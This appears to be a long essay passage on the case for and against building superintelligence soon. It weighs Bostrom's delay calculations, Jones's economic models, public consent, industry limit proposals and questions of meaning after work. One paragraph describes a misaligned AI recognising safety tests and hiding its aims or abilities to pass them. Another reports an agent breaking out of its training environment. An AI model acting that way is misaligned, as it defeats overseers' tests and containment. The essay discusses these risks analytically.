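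Bostrom calls 1,400 years conservative because it leaves out more radical possibilities, such as uploading a mind and keeping backup copies. Including them would raise the limit further but also make the decision depend even more on an outcome that may be impossible.

Some people who discussed the paper with him online also objected that he considers no outcome worse than death. If a few people used a superintelligence to keep everyone else in permanent servitude, a very long life would make things worse. Anyone who thinks this is a serious possibility should accept a lower risk than the table gives.

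### How long to wait

Besides launching superintelligence now or never, people could launch it later. Let P be the risk of catastrophe if they launch it today, g the fraction by which safety research lowers that risk each year, and m a person's yearly chance of dying from other causes.

Waiting a year lowers the risk of catastrophe by g × P. It also exposes each person to a chance m of dying before the launch. But that death costs her the long life only if the launch would have succeeded, which has a probability of 1 − P. So it is better to wait while

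g × P > m × (1 − P)

and to launch once P has fallen to m / (m + g). With 40 years left on average, Bostrom takes m to be one in 40, or 2.5%. If safety research lowers the risk by 10% a year, the time to launch is when P reaches 20%. Starting from 50%, that takes about nine years.

This simplifies Bostrom's formula, which gives 19% and 9.4 years. The table shows why an intermediate wait is best.

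| Years waited | Risk of catastrophe at launch | Chance of living until launch | Chance of reaching the long life |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 100% | 50% |
| 5 | 30% | 88% | 62% |
| 9 | 19% | 80% | 64% |
| 20 | 6% | 61% | 57% |
| 40 | 0.7% | 37% | 37% |

Under Bostrom's formula, the wait before launching superintelligence is longest when safety research progresses at a moderate pace. From a starting risk of 50%, the formula gives no wait if the risk falls by 1% a year, about nine years if it falls by 5% or 10%, and four if it falls by half. Waiting reduces the risk too little to be worthwhile when progress is very slow, and very fast progress soon makes the launch safe enough.

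Nobody has measured g, and experts disagree widely about P. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), by Katja Grace and colleagues, surveyed 2,778 AI researchers. Their median estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment was 5%. Under the rule, someone who accepted that estimate would launch at once, while someone who put the risk at 99% would wait about fifteen years, provided the risk fell by 10% a year.

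Bostrom's value for m is probably too high for this purpose. He spreads deaths evenly over time, which in effect assumes that a child is as likely to die this year as a 90-year-old. But most people are young and will die decades from now, so the current 170,000 deaths a day amount to only about 0.75% of the world's population a year. With m at 0.75%, the best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to 7%, and the wait from a starting risk of 50% doubles to almost nineteen years. Allowing for the aging of today's population during the wait would shorten it by a few years.

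### Discounting, better lives and risk aversion

Bostrom then adds complications one at a time. The table gives the results of his formulas for a starting risk of 50% that falls by 10% a year, with m back at 2.5%.

| Assumptions | Risk at launch | Wait |
|---|---|---|
| Basic formula | 19% | 9.4 years |
| Each later year counts 3% less than the one before | 15% | 11.3 years |
| The same, and life after success is twice as good | 25% | 6.7 years |
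| The same, and people are averse to risk | 21% | 8.4 years |

Discounting lengthens the wait because most of the long life that success would bring is in the distant future, while a catastrophe would kill people soon. A better life after success shortens the wait, but even if that life were infinitely good, it would still be worth waiting until the risk fell to 34%, because people killed in a catastrophe would never get to live it.

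Few people would flip a coin to decide whether they died now or lived twice as long. To allow for this, Bostrom raises the number of discounted, quality-adjusted years to the power 0.74, so that doubling them makes them only 1.67 times as valuable. This changes his answer by less than two years.

The adjustment may be too small. Bostrom took the exponent from studies of choices about ordinary lifespans, and nobody has experience of choosing between 40 years and 1,400. With that exponent, 1,400 years are worth about fourteen times as much as 40, if later years are not discounted. A person could reasonably think them only twice as valuable, and would then refuse any risk above 50% in the simple test.

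### A pause after AGI

So far the risk has been assumed to fall at a steady rate. Bostrom expects it to fall fastest just after someone builds an AGI, because safety researchers could then study the system itself and use it in their work. He imagines weeks or months of very rapid progress, then about a year of fast progress, then a slowdown once researchers have solved the easier problems.

Suppose the risk is 20% when AGI arrives and researchers halve it in the first year. Under the waiting rule, a 20% risk justifies waiting if it is falling by more than 10% a year, so it is worth waiting that first year. Once the risk is 10%, it would have to be falling by more than 22.5% a year to justify waiting longer. If progress has slowed to less than that, the rule implies launching.

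In most of Bostrom's scenarios, the best pause lasts from a few months to a few years. In some, people should hurry towards AGI to reach the productive period sooner. He sums this up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth".

He also models safety tests. A system with a 30% risk of causing a catastrophe fails each test 30% of the time, so repeated passes make a launch look safer and failures justify more delay. This assumes that a dangerous system can't recognise a test and behave safely just to pass it. *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström's reply to Bostrom and Amodei, cites growing evidence that today's AI models can recognise their situation. This ability could let a misaligned superintelligence hide its aims or abilities, in which case repeated passes might be very weak evidence of safety.

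Bostrom also lists more than a dozen ways a pause could go wrong. If it came too early, people might conclude that it was pointless and refuse to pause later, when it would help. Research might move to secret military projects. Chips and algorithms might keep improving, so that AI advanced suddenly when the pause ended. A short pause might also turn into a permanent ban. He would prefer the leading company to spend its lead on safety, since that kind of pause ends by itself when a rival catches up. But he notes that the lead is now only a few months, which is hardly enough for the pauses his own model favours.

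These possible failures are good reasons to care about how and when a pause happens, but weaker reasons to oppose pausing in general. Bostrom doesn't estimate how likely each one is, and several, such as secret military research, could happen without a pause.

### Economic growth against extinction

In *The AI Dilemma* (2024), the economist Charles Jones asks how much risk of extinction people should accept for the sake of economic growth. This is the final version of the paper that the earlier figures for the value of a year of life came from.

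In his first model, each year of using advanced AI makes people 10% richer but carries a 1% chance of human extinction. Both numbers are invented for illustration. Using it for another year is worth it as long as

growth rate / yearly risk of extinction > value of a year of life

with the value of a year measured in years' worth of consumption. For the average American it is 6, and 10% divided by 1% is 10, so it makes sense to start. That value rises as people get richer, and they should stop when it reaches 10.

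How soon that happens depends on the curvature of utility. With a curvature of 1, as in the logarithmic formula, people should go on for 40 years and become 55 times richer, with a one in three risk of extinction. With a curvature of 2, they should stop after four and a half years, by which time they are 57% richer and have run a 4% risk of extinction. If the yearly risk is 2% instead of 1%, the ratio is only 5, and they should never start.

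Poorer people have more reason to accept the risk. By the logarithmic formula, a year of life on $3 a day is worth 2.4 years' consumption, so someone that poor should accept a yearly risk of up to 4.2% in return for 10% growth, while the average American should accept no more than 1.7%. The calculation assumes that the growth would reach the poor, which recent experience gives little reason to expect.

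In a second model, Jones supposes that people face the whole risk at once, when they first use the AI. He then works out the largest risk worth taking.

| What AI brings | Curvature about 1 | Curvature of 2 | Curvature of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth of 10% a year instead of 2% | 35% | 4.9% | 1.9% |
| Unlimited consumption at once | 93% | 7.1% | 2.6% |
| Growth of 10%, and half the yearly risk of death | 57% | 29% | 26.5% |

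If the utility function has a curvature of 2 or more, even unlimited wealth is worth only a small risk of catastrophe. Halving the death rate, which doubles life expectancy in the model from 100 years to 200, is worth a much larger risk, because extra years of life do not lose value the way extra consumption does.

Jones's results therefore support the ranking in the previous section. For people in rich countries, longer life is the main reason to accept a large risk and abundance adds little, though abundance alone might justify a substantial risk for someone in extreme poverty.

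Jones leaves out the option of waiting for AI to become safer. Houlden added it in *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’* (2024) and, after correcting an error in the code, found that a pause is best under some assumptions.

### People who do not exist yet

Bostrom became known for the opposite emphasis. In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), he argued from the impersonal view that lowering existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years. He reasoned that humanity's future could last for billions of years, so that gain in the chance of having it outweighs almost any delay.

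The waiting rule also works for the impersonal view if m becomes the yearly chance that something other than AI destroys humanity. Individual deaths no longer count, because other people replace those who die. If that chance is 0.1% a year and safety research again lowers the AI risk by 10% a year, launch should wait until P falls to about 1%. That takes 37 years if P starts at 50%, and fifteen years if it starts at the surveyed researchers' 5%. On the person-affecting view, with Bostrom's figures, someone who starts from 5% should launch immediately.

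So the choice of moral view matters more than any of the refinements in Bostrom's paper. Häggström is infuriated that Bostrom published the half of the analysis that favours speed and left the other half for later, because this lets Bostrom disown any reckless conclusion as a mere calculation. Bostrom replied to similar complaints online that he does not hold the person-affecting view as a complete morality. He thinks it may be part of a more plausible view, and that it is useful to work out one part at a time. That is reasonable in philosophy, but a politician who remembers only the surgery analogy will not know what the analysis left out.

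A reader of the paper tried a compromise, in which people care mostly about themselves but would give up a tenth of their life expectancy for the sake of all future generations. In the example where the risk starts at 50%, this lengthens the wait from nine years to almost twenty and cuts the risk at launch from 19% to 6%. Someone who only partly accepts the impersonal view can therefore still favor much more caution than Bostrom's figures suggest.

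The first of three main replies is that the impersonal view goes too far, because there are so many possible future people that everyone now alive hardly matters by comparison. This is a good reason not to accept all of the view's conclusions, but it doesn't show that future people count for nothing, and the compromise gives them only a tenth of the weight.

*Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating* offers a second reply. If AI replaced humanity, the disaster would fall on the eight billion people now alive, but AI systems could still spread through the universe, so the far future need not be empty. This reply works only if those systems had lives worth living or did something else of value. They might instead turn the galaxy into something nobody would want, and someone who cares specifically about human descendants would count the far future as a total loss either way.

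In Jones's model, giving the future more weight lowers the largest acceptable risk of catastrophe in exchange for unlimited consumption from 7% to 3%. But if AI also halves the death rate, the acceptable risk rises above 90%, because every future generation lives longer too. That result depends on the assumption that humanity must use the AI now or never get those longer lives. If people could wait for a safer system and get them later, most of the reason for taking such a risk would disappear.

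### Children and a continuing world

People also care about things other than how long and how well they live. A grandmother may care more about the world going on after her death than about living to 1,000. Häggström thinks most ordinary people would find it mad to be asked what risk of extinction in 2030 they would accept in exchange for such a life.

Bostrom suggests that old people might accept a later launch of superintelligence for the sake of their grandchildren, while young people might want an earlier one for the sake of their parents, and he expects the two to roughly cancel out. He may be right about care for living relatives, but this leaves out the wish that there still be people in 200 years. Bostrom agreed in the online discussion that this wish belongs in a different analysis.

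The same discussion compares two launches that give each person the same life expectancy. The first has a 97% chance of killing everyone. The second is certain to kill 97% of people, chosen at random, and to give the rest 1,400 years. The simple test cannot distinguish them, but almost everyone would call the second launch mass murder, and the first seems even worse to anyone who wants humanity to survive.

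Bostrom replied that the test shows only when life expectancy rises, not that the risk is acceptable. He added that killing people deliberately may differ morally from allowing technology to develop, and that some people object to unequal outcomes even when everyone had the same chance. The first point is fair, and people who quote the 97% figure should include it. The other two are reasons to think the second launch is especially bad, but they don't make the first launch acceptable.

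### The old, the sick and the young

The launch date that is best for the average person suits few people, because the best date depends on age. A 20-year-old in a rich country has roughly a 0.1% chance of dying in the next year. Under the waiting rule, if the risk of catastrophe falls by 10% a year, she should want to wait until it is down to about 1%. An 80-year-old has roughly a 6% chance of dying in the next year and should be willing to launch at 38%. If the risk of catastrophe starts at 50%, the 80-year-old would wait less than three years and the 20-year-old more than twenty, even allowing for the rise in her own risk of death as she gets older.

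With an early launch, the young would therefore take a risk mostly for the benefit of the old and the sick. Bostrom replies that many moral views give extra weight to the worst off, which favours an earlier launch. Ill or poor people have less to lose, and people close to death cannot wait for better odds. The poor also die sooner than the rich, on average.

It is disputable whether the old are worse off, since someone who dies at 80 has had four times as much life as someone who dies at 20. Bostrom considers the idea that a person is like a cup that is full at about seventy, so further years add little. He accepts that this would make it best to wait much longer, but he rejects the idea because old age seems unattractive mainly because of illness and loneliness, which a successful superintelligence might remove. He also cites a study of hospital patients over 80, in which more than two-thirds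 would give up at most one month of their remaining year in exchange for excellent health.

The study is good evidence that old people value their lives, but it doesn't settle whose claim is stronger when a treatment that might save the old could kill the young. Most people would probably let an 80-year-old take a desperate gamble with his own life, but would object if the gamble also put his granddaughter's life at risk.

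### Nobody has agreed to the operation

The surgery analogy is weakest on consent. A surgeon may not operate on a patient who refuses, even if the patient will die without surgery. A company that launched a superintelligence would be operating on eight billion people without asking most of them for consent.

Häggström points out that Bostrom's paper does not discuss consent. He accepts that requiring everyone's agreement would amount to a ban, and asks instead for the consent of a solid majority of the world's population.

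Defenders of speed can answer that the dying have not consented to delay either. This is true, and a healthy majority might outvote people who have no time left. But exposing someone to a new danger is importantly different from failing to save her. Because of this difference, medical ethics forbids doctors to test a promising drug on unwilling patients, however many lives it might save.

The closest thing to a vote so far is a September 2026 AP-NORC Center poll that asked American adults about the pace of AI. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that 64% thought it too fast, 27% about right and 8% too slow. About eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a similar share for protecting workers.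 According to CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it, and are optimistic about the scientific advances it may bring.

These polls are strong evidence that most Americans have not agreed to go faster. They are much weaker evidence of what Americans think about superintelligence, because people were judging AI in general, and many were thinking of their jobs. A better poll would ask how many years people would wait for a cure to lower the risk of extinction by a given amount. It would also have to include other countries, since Americans are about 4% of the people who would share the risk.

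### A patient who would rather wait

Sick people do not always want what would be good for them according to Bostrom's calculation. Emma Pierson, an AI professor at the University of California, Berkeley, carries a mutation that makes breast and ovarian cancer much more likely. Women with her mutation have a one in four risk of breast cancer by the age of 40, and her mother, who also carries it, developed the disease at 45. Pierson was 35 and had recently had her ovaries removed. As a student, she wanted to use AI to detect cancer, and Amodei was her mentor.

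In *I'd Rather Risk Cancer Than See AI Move This Fast* (The Atlantic, June 2026), Pierson writes that she hopes for delays. She would cheer for more powerful AI if curing cancer were its only result, but she thinks it will change much else and that institutions aren't ready.

Her example is the release of Anthropic's Fable 5. Anthropic feared that people would use the model to make biological weapons, so it blocked the model from answering most basic biology questions, which made it less useful for cancer research than weaker models. A few days later the American government barred foreign nationals from using it, and Anthropic shut it down entirely for a time. The rushed release both created a danger and delayed the benefits.

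Pierson doesn't believe AI will cure cancer soon, so she thinks she is giving up less than Amodei would say. A patient with the same mutation who expected a cure within ten years might choose differently. Someone with motor neurone disease might too, because even a short pause could be fatal for them.

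## Asking what superintelligence is for once needs are met

A superintelligence would do a great deal besides curing cancer, and the arguments from disease, scarcity and drudgery don't explain what the rest would be for. If someone built one, kept it under control and used it to meet every material need, three questions would still be open.

1. How much intelligence did the needs call for, and why build more than that?
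2. What would the systems do next?
3. What would people do?

A good answer to one of these may not help with the others. Gardening might keep a retired nurse happy, but it wouldn't explain why anyone built superintelligence.

### How much is enough

A need justifies only enough capability to meet it. A village that needs 10,000 litres of clean water a day has a good reason to buy a pump that supplies that much, but not one that supplies a million.

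Suppose a company could build any of four AIs, each more capable than the last. The numbers are invented.

| AI | Share of the need it meets | Total risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 1% |
| B | 90% | 2% |
| C | 100% | 4% |
| D | 100% | 8% |

The need is a reason to prefer B to A, and perhaps C to B, depending on how bad the remaining tenth is. It is not a reason to prefer D to C, because D doubles the risk without helping anyone further.

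The sufficient level of intelligence may still be high. If only a mind far beyond any human's could stop ageing, that would be a reason to build one. Even then, more intelligence would stop helping past some point. In the ten-year project described earlier, going from thinking a hundred times faster to thinking infinitely fast saves only about two weeks.

Nobody knows in advance how much intelligence a cure takes. That uncertainty is a better reason to increase AI capability in small steps, checking after each one whether the need has been met, than to build more than we expect to need. A defender of superintelligence might want a safety margin like the one engineers build into bridges, but unlike extra strength in a bridge, extra capability makes an AI more dangerous.

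A defender could also point out that new needs keep appearing, as the need for dialysis did. That is true, so the sufficient level may rise for a long time. But the defender would still have to name each new need and show that the existing AI could not meet it.

AI companies have usually given a looser reason for going on. OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) gave as its first reason for building the technology, despite the risks, that it would lead to a much better world than people can imagine today. That may be right, but if people can't imagine that world, they can't work out how much intelligence would be enough to reach it.

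### The dispute over limits

On 30 November 2026, Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, proposed limiting AI after all. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, they write that keeping people in control is both the reason to go on building AI and the reason to limit "how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people". The limits would loosen as safety methods improved and people became more capable. A company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit.

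They add that they would rather never build superintelligence than build it in a way that gives up human control. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI paused both the training and testing of its strongest models in September because an agent had broken out of its closed training environment. The company wants shared rules so that cautious developers don't fall behind. But the proposal doesn't specify where the first limit should be, who would check, or what would happen to a company that broke it.

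In the commentary *People must remain in control of the future*, Downes (2026) calls the proposal a fancy way of saying there are no limits. He is right that it has no ceiling, since good enough safety research would eventually permit any level of intelligence. But he is a little harsh, because a company that must wait until it can pass a test still faces a temporary limit.

OpenAI wants to measure progress by perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text. If a model gives the words that actually come next the probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on up to p_N, then

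loss = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N

perplexity = e^loss

A model that gives every correct word a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8, as if it were choosing among eight equally likely words. Lower scores are better. Pachocki published OpenAI's figures, though he knew they would show competitors where the company stood. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes someone at METR, a group that evaluates AI models, who doubts that perplexity is quite the right measure but thinks it is much better than counting computing power. Researchers keep getting more out of the same chips, and perplexity reflects that improvement.

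Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied to Pachocki in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), four days after the Altman and Brockman proposal. He published Anthropic's figures in return and said he was eager to work on shared measures. He calls loss an excellent research tool but sees drawbacks in using it to set a limit. Loss measures a model only after the first stage of training, in which the model learns to predict text. It does not cover the later stage, in which the model learns by trial and error to write code or solve scientific problems.

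Some evidence suggests that the later stage matters a great deal. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov found that among models anyone can download, those with the same perplexity still improved on a broad index of ability, about half as fast as the best such models overall. If the leading companies' models behave the same way, which Ivanov thinks is far from certain, a cap on perplexity would at most halve the speed of progress.

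In September, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies must slow down so that safety work can catch up, even as he repeated his forecast of rapid cures and mentioned that his father had died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later. On the same day as OpenAI's proposal, he announced that Anthropic would delay the first stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks, as Landymore (2026) reports in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*.

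| Proposal | What it would limit | When AI could become more capable |
|---|---|---|
| Altman and Brockman | How far AI exceeds people | When companies can show that people would stay in control |
| Amodei | How fast AI improves | At a pace that lets safety work keep up |
| A limit based on need | How capable AI becomes | When someone names a need that existing AI can't meet |

Altman, Brockman and Amodei have all used curing disease and creating abundance as reasons to build superintelligence, but nobody in this dispute has proposed the limit in the last row. The three men are asking how much intelligence people can handle safely. Safety matters more in an emergency, but a perfectly safe superintelligence could still be far more capable than any patient needs. Constantin reports that OpenAI leaves society to decide how far AI should exceed human intelligence. To decide that, a society would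 need some idea of what the extra intelligence was for.

Amodei (2026) comes closer to the subject in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, where he writes that the question was never only whether to build AI but also how, by which he means how carefully. But one could build AI very carefully and still not know when to stop.

### What the systems would do next

Most of the needs superintelligence is meant to meet recur. People have to eat every day and new viruses will keep appearing, so some AI would stay in use permanently, unlike an antibiotic, which people stop taking when the infection has gone.

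Keeping a need met usually takes less intelligence than working out how to meet it. The discovery of insulin won a Nobel Prize, but patients now inject it themselves. If a superintelligence designed cheap farms, good vaccines and reliable household robots, much simpler systems could probably run them. The superintelligence would then have very little left to do for anyone in need, but its owners would still have the data centres and want them to earn money.

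The philosopher William MacAskill thinks almost nobody has described what society should be like after superintelligence. In Forethought's *What sort of post-superintelligence society should we aim for?* (2026), he notes that AI leaders have named particular benefits, such as cures, better mental health and great wealth. He says this falls far short of a complete vision, because superintelligence would change more about the world than people's health and wealth. A list of benefits doesn't specify who would hold power, how people would settle disagreements, or what they would do if two benefits conflicted.

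MacAskill rejects two ways of filling the gap. One is to design an ideal society and aim for it. Thinkers since Plato have tried this, and later generations have found most of the results appalling. The other is to solve the most urgent problems one at a time without any larger plan. He sees a lot of merit in that, but thinks it fails when many huge problems arrive together. It gives a government no way to decide whether to speed AI up to get cures sooner or slow it down to gain wisdom and security, and it may encourage people to pursue quick benefits that make the long-run future worse.

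His alternative is "viatopia", a halfway stage from which a society is well placed to reach a future close to the best possible, even if nobody yet knows what that future would look like. A teenager who doesn't know what she wants to do with her life can still see that a good education will help. Similarly, MacAskill thinks people can identify things that would help a society whatever it later decided to aim for. His provisional list includes:

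- material abundance, scientific knowledge and technological capability
- the ability to avoid war and to gain from trade
- a very low risk of catastrophe
- a wide range of possible futures still open
- people who can reflect on their values, and debates that better arguments tend to win.

MacAskill takes the idea from the philosopher John Rawls, whose original list of things that people want whatever else they want includes health, wealth and the free choice of occupation. The three benefits that advocates promise would therefore be part of the preparation for a good future, a more modest role than company manifestos usually give them.

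### Whether viatopia answers the question

MacAskill defines a viatopia more precisely as a society whose expected value is at least half that of a guaranteed best feasible outcome, where "best feasible" means better than 99.99% of the ways things could go. If the best feasible outcome is worth 100, a society with a 60% chance of a future worth 90 and a 40% chance of one worth nothing is a viatopia, because its expected value is 54, above the threshold of 50.

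But so does a society with a 51% chance of the best future and a 49% chance of extinction, if extinction counts as zero. MacAskill's list of features would rule that society out, because the list includes a very low risk of catastrophe. He also offers another version for people who don't think value can be added up in this way. That version requires a very high chance of a near-best outcome, so it would rule the society out too, and it seems closer to what he means.

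In Viatopia, the systems would help people keep the peace, understand their options and argue more productively. But MacAskill deliberately postpones the question of what superintelligence is ultimately for. He and Toby Ord had earlier proposed a "long reflection", in which humanity would make itself safe and then debate what a good future would be. He now thinks the debate might not take very long with superintelligent help.

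Postponing is sensible when one expects to know more later, but it isn't completely neutral, because judging that a society is on track for a near-best future requires a rough idea of which futures are good. A community that wants to live with little technology would not agree that more technological capability helps with every goal. Robert Nozick's idea of many communities with different ways of life, which people are free to join or leave, would accommodate that community better. MacAskill mentions this as one form a viatopia might take.

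One reader of the essay also objected that "we" have never agreed on anything important, so expecting a useful consensus is itself utopian. Another asked whether a safe superintelligence wouldn't be much better than humans at answering such questions. It might be, but people who simply adopted its answer would not have chosen their future, and choosing is a large part of what MacAskill wants to protect.

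Viatopia is also a weak reason to build superintelligence. MacAskill starts from the fact that companies are racing to build it and asks how to make the best of that. Most of what he lists, including peace, low risk and better debate, would be worth having before superintelligence is built. Keeping options open even favours waiting, because people who wait can still build superintelligence later, but may be unable to go back once they have.

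### Losing the job and losing the need for effort

In *Deep Utopia* (2024), Bostrom asks what people would do if everything had gone well. He distinguishes a world where nobody needs paid work from one where nobody needs to make any effort.

Without paid work, people might struggle to enjoy so much leisure, as Keynes worried, but they would still have practical reasons to do many things. They would run to stay fit, study to learn Italian, and get up at night when the baby cried. In a more extreme world, which Bostrom calls "post-instrumental", effort would get people nothing they couldn't have without it. A drug would keep them fit, a device would teach them Italian, and a robot would look after the baby better than they could.

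Bostrom takes parenting as the hardest case. If a robot never lost its temper and taught a child more effectively, a loving parent might have to admit that it was selfish to insist on doing the job herself. Lederman, a philosopher at the University of Texas at Austin, isn't sure. In *ChatGPT and the Meaning of Life*, he points out that much of the care people give each other is for small needs, and suggests that the value of doing it for each other might outweigh doing it less well than a robot would.

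People cite retirement as evidence that life without work is fine. One reader of Lederman's essay wrote that he had been retired for over four years, spent his time on films, books and video games, and was happy without looking for meaning. Many retired people could say the same, but most of them still cook, exercise and help with grandchildren because it is useful. Their experience shows that people can do without jobs, but it is much weaker evidence that they can do without being useful.

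Bostrom offers five candidates for what would remain.

| Candidate | What it involves | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Pleasure | Enjoying life, possibly far more than a present-day brain can | Waking up delighted every morning |
| Rich experience | Taking that pleasure in things that deserve attention | Understanding a beautiful proof |
| Activity for its own sake | Doing things as well as feeling things | Dancing |
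| Artificial purpose | Setting a goal in order to have something to strive for | Climbing a mountain without help from robots |
| Social and cultural ties | Meeting wishes that only a particular person can meet | Going to a daughter's wedding |

The last of these would best survive superintelligence, because a daughter who wants her father at her wedding would not accept a robot in his place, however capable it was. It also needs no new technology. Lindsey reaches a similar view by another route, and thinks humans exist first of all to make other humans, look after them and enjoy their company. He fairly calls this a statement of faith, but many people who have never read philosophy would agree with him.

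Boredom might still set in after a few centuries. The Economist cites Peer, a character in Greg Egan's novel *Permutation City*, who is immortal and can rewrite his own mind. He gives himself one passion after another, from mathematics to opera, and ends up devoted to table legs. Peer is perfectly content, but if his life still seems to have gone wrong, people must want more than contentment.

### The experience machine

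Nozick turned that reaction into an argument in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). He imagined a machine that could give people any experiences they liked. Someone floating in its tank would think she was writing a great novel or making a friend, and would not know that none of it was real. The argument then goes roughly like this:

1. If nothing mattered to people except their experiences, they would have no reason to refuse the machine.
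2. They do have good reason to refuse it.
3. So something besides experience matters to them.

Nozick suggested that people want to do certain things, not just feel as if they were doing them. They also want to be a certain kind of person, which someone floating in a tank is not, and to be in touch with a reality that people didn't make.

Philosophers have mostly attacked the second premise. In *If You Like It, Does It Matter If It's Real?* (2010), Felipe De Brigard asked students to imagine learning that they had spent their whole lives in such a machine and could now leave. When he told them nothing about their life outside, nearly half chose to stay. So part of the reluctance to plug in probably comes from attachment to the life people already have. But about half were willing to give up a familiar life for an unknown one because it was real, which is hard to explain if people care only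 about experience.

If Nozick is right, the first two candidates on Bostrom's list would not be enough, since an experience machine could supply both. Nozick also imagined a "result machine" that produces in the world whatever result a person would have produced. This is much closer to superintelligence than the experience machine is, because the cancer patients would really recover and the houses would really stand. Nozick thought people would still object, because they want to live their own lives rather than have a machine do it for them. That objection is convincing for someone's marriage or novel, but less so for a tax return. For a cure it sounds monstrous, because the patient wants to get well and doesn't much care who provides the cure.

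### Games

The philosopher Bernard Suits thought people whose needs were all met would play games, and he didn't mean this as an insult. In *The Grasshopper* (1978), he defined playing a game as a voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles. A golfer wants to get the ball in the hole, but she accepts a rule against carrying it there because without the rule there would be no golf.

Suits's argument has three premises. In utopia people already have everything that effort could get them. They would still want to strive for something, because a life without striving would be empty. And where nothing stands in their way, they can strive only against obstacles they have chosen. He concludes that the activities left to them would be games. Suits imagines a man called John Striver who grows tired of leisure and wants to build houses. The utopians let him, though they can have a house whenever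 they like, so his carpentry is a game in the same sense as golf.

Lederman prefers the term "artificial projects" because it covers activities that few people would call games. Captain Scott did not have to go to the South Pole, and tourists now pay to ski the last degree of latitude to it although aircraft can land there. Chess has become more popular since a computer beat the world champion in 1997, and people kept doing the high jump after the invention of aeroplanes.

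Another reader of his essay replied that people watch a high jump to see a human jump, but mostly want the product in art and intellectual work. This seems right about medicine and engineering but only partly right about art, since a forged Vermeer loses most of its price when buyers learn who painted it. Mathematics falls somewhere in between. Students happily prove theorems that others proved long ago, but the young mathematicians in the MIT survey who said they would be unhappy if an AI solved their problem evidently didn't see their research as that kind of exercise.

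Not everyone can treat a lost vocation as a sport. Lee Sedol, one of the greatest Go players, retired three years after losing to DeepMind's AlphaGo, explaining that even if he became number one, there was "an entity that cannot be defeated". Suits had a similar worry at the end of his book, where the Grasshopper fears that people who discovered they had only been playing games would decide their lives were not worth living.

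### Lederman's dread

Lederman admits that about once a week he feels dread at the thought of everyone losing their work. He spends most of his essay examining whether the dread is justified, and concludes that it isn't, or not entirely.

Lederman starts with discovery. He used to believe that making discoveries is good in itself, so people would permanently lose something if machines made them all first. He changed his mind after imagining that historians learn of an alien who discovered penicillin thousands of years before Alexander Fleming. Nobody would think Fleming's life had gone worse, because he still saved huge numbers of people. Lederman concludes that the results of a discovery matter, including the discoverer's joy, but being first does not.

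The example shows that being first matters less than it seems, but it leaves out most of what AI would take away. Fleming worked without the alien's help, and his patients needed his work. A biologist in Lederman's future would find the answer already in the database and the patients cured.

Lederman finds the loss of service harder to accept. He thinks working to meet other people's needs, unlike being first, is good in itself, and it would mostly disappear in a world without needs. But he thinks that some pessimists who conclude such a world would be worse overall forget how bad most jobs are. He cites Luo Huazhang, a former factory worker in China who quit, cycled to Tibet and wrote a post praising "lying flat" that became hugely popular with overworked young people. He also finds it narcissistic to lament the end of other people's suffering because it "deprives you of the chance to be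 a hero". And he thinks love, friendship and art matter more than work and would more than make up for its loss.

People can grieve for something even when they are better off without it. In the Alpine valley where Lederman's wife's parents live, the local dialects have separate words for boiled chestnuts, dried chestnuts, and chestnuts that are dried and then boiled. Young people no longer speak these dialects, but even the old villagers don't want to go back to a time when they couldn't be sure of a meal. Lederman expects to grieve for work in the same way. His grandchildren might not, since they would never have learned to measure themselves by it.

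He has less of an answer to one last fear, which he shares with the computer scientist Douglas Hofstadter. People who will never make a great discovery can still follow the work of those who do and feel part of the effort. If superintelligent systems were as incomprehensible to humans as humans are to cockroaches, nobody could follow their work or feel part of it. Love, games and a cure for cancer wouldn't replace that. This is a reason to want AI that people can understand, even if it makes discoveries more slowly.

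### Why the cure for cancer gets the attention

Teslo has an explanation for why AI companies keep talking about cancer when people mostly fear losing their place in the world. She argues that modern societies have become very good at describing and valuing health, comfort and the relief of physical pain, but worse at talking about dignity, purpose and what makes a life worthwhile. She attributes the decline partly to the weakening of religion and civic life, where people used to find the words for these things. So when AI leaders look for one benefit great enough to justify everything else, they choose curing disease, because people still know how to judge its value.

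If she is right, people cite curing cancer so often because it is easy to praise, whether or not it would settle what superintelligence is for. She thinks the same lack of words distorts the opposing side. Opponents of data centres complain about water and electricity, but she suspects these are respectable substitutes for a vaguer fear that the machines will make people unnecessary.

But plenty of people can talk about dignity. Pope Leo XIV has warned that AI threatens it, and trade unions have talked about it for more than a century. A simpler explanation is that nearly everybody wants a cure for cancer, while people disagree about what makes life worthwhile, so a company that wants broad support will talk about curing cancer. One could test the two explanations by asking religious people with a rich vocabulary for purpose how much the promise of cures impresses them. Teslo's account predicts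 that it would impress them less than it impresses others. If it impressed them just as much, disagreement would be the better explanation.

Teslo's suspicion about data centres is also difficult to check, and a little unfair to someone whose electricity bill has gone up.

### Whether a cure has to come with a purpose

A defender of superintelligence can say that relieving suffering is a sufficient purpose, and that people who offer a cure don't have to explain what the cured should live for. Surgeons replace knees without asking patients where they plan to walk. Smallpox killed roughly 300 million people in the twentieth century, and it would have been wrong to withhold the vaccine until people agreed on the meaning of life.

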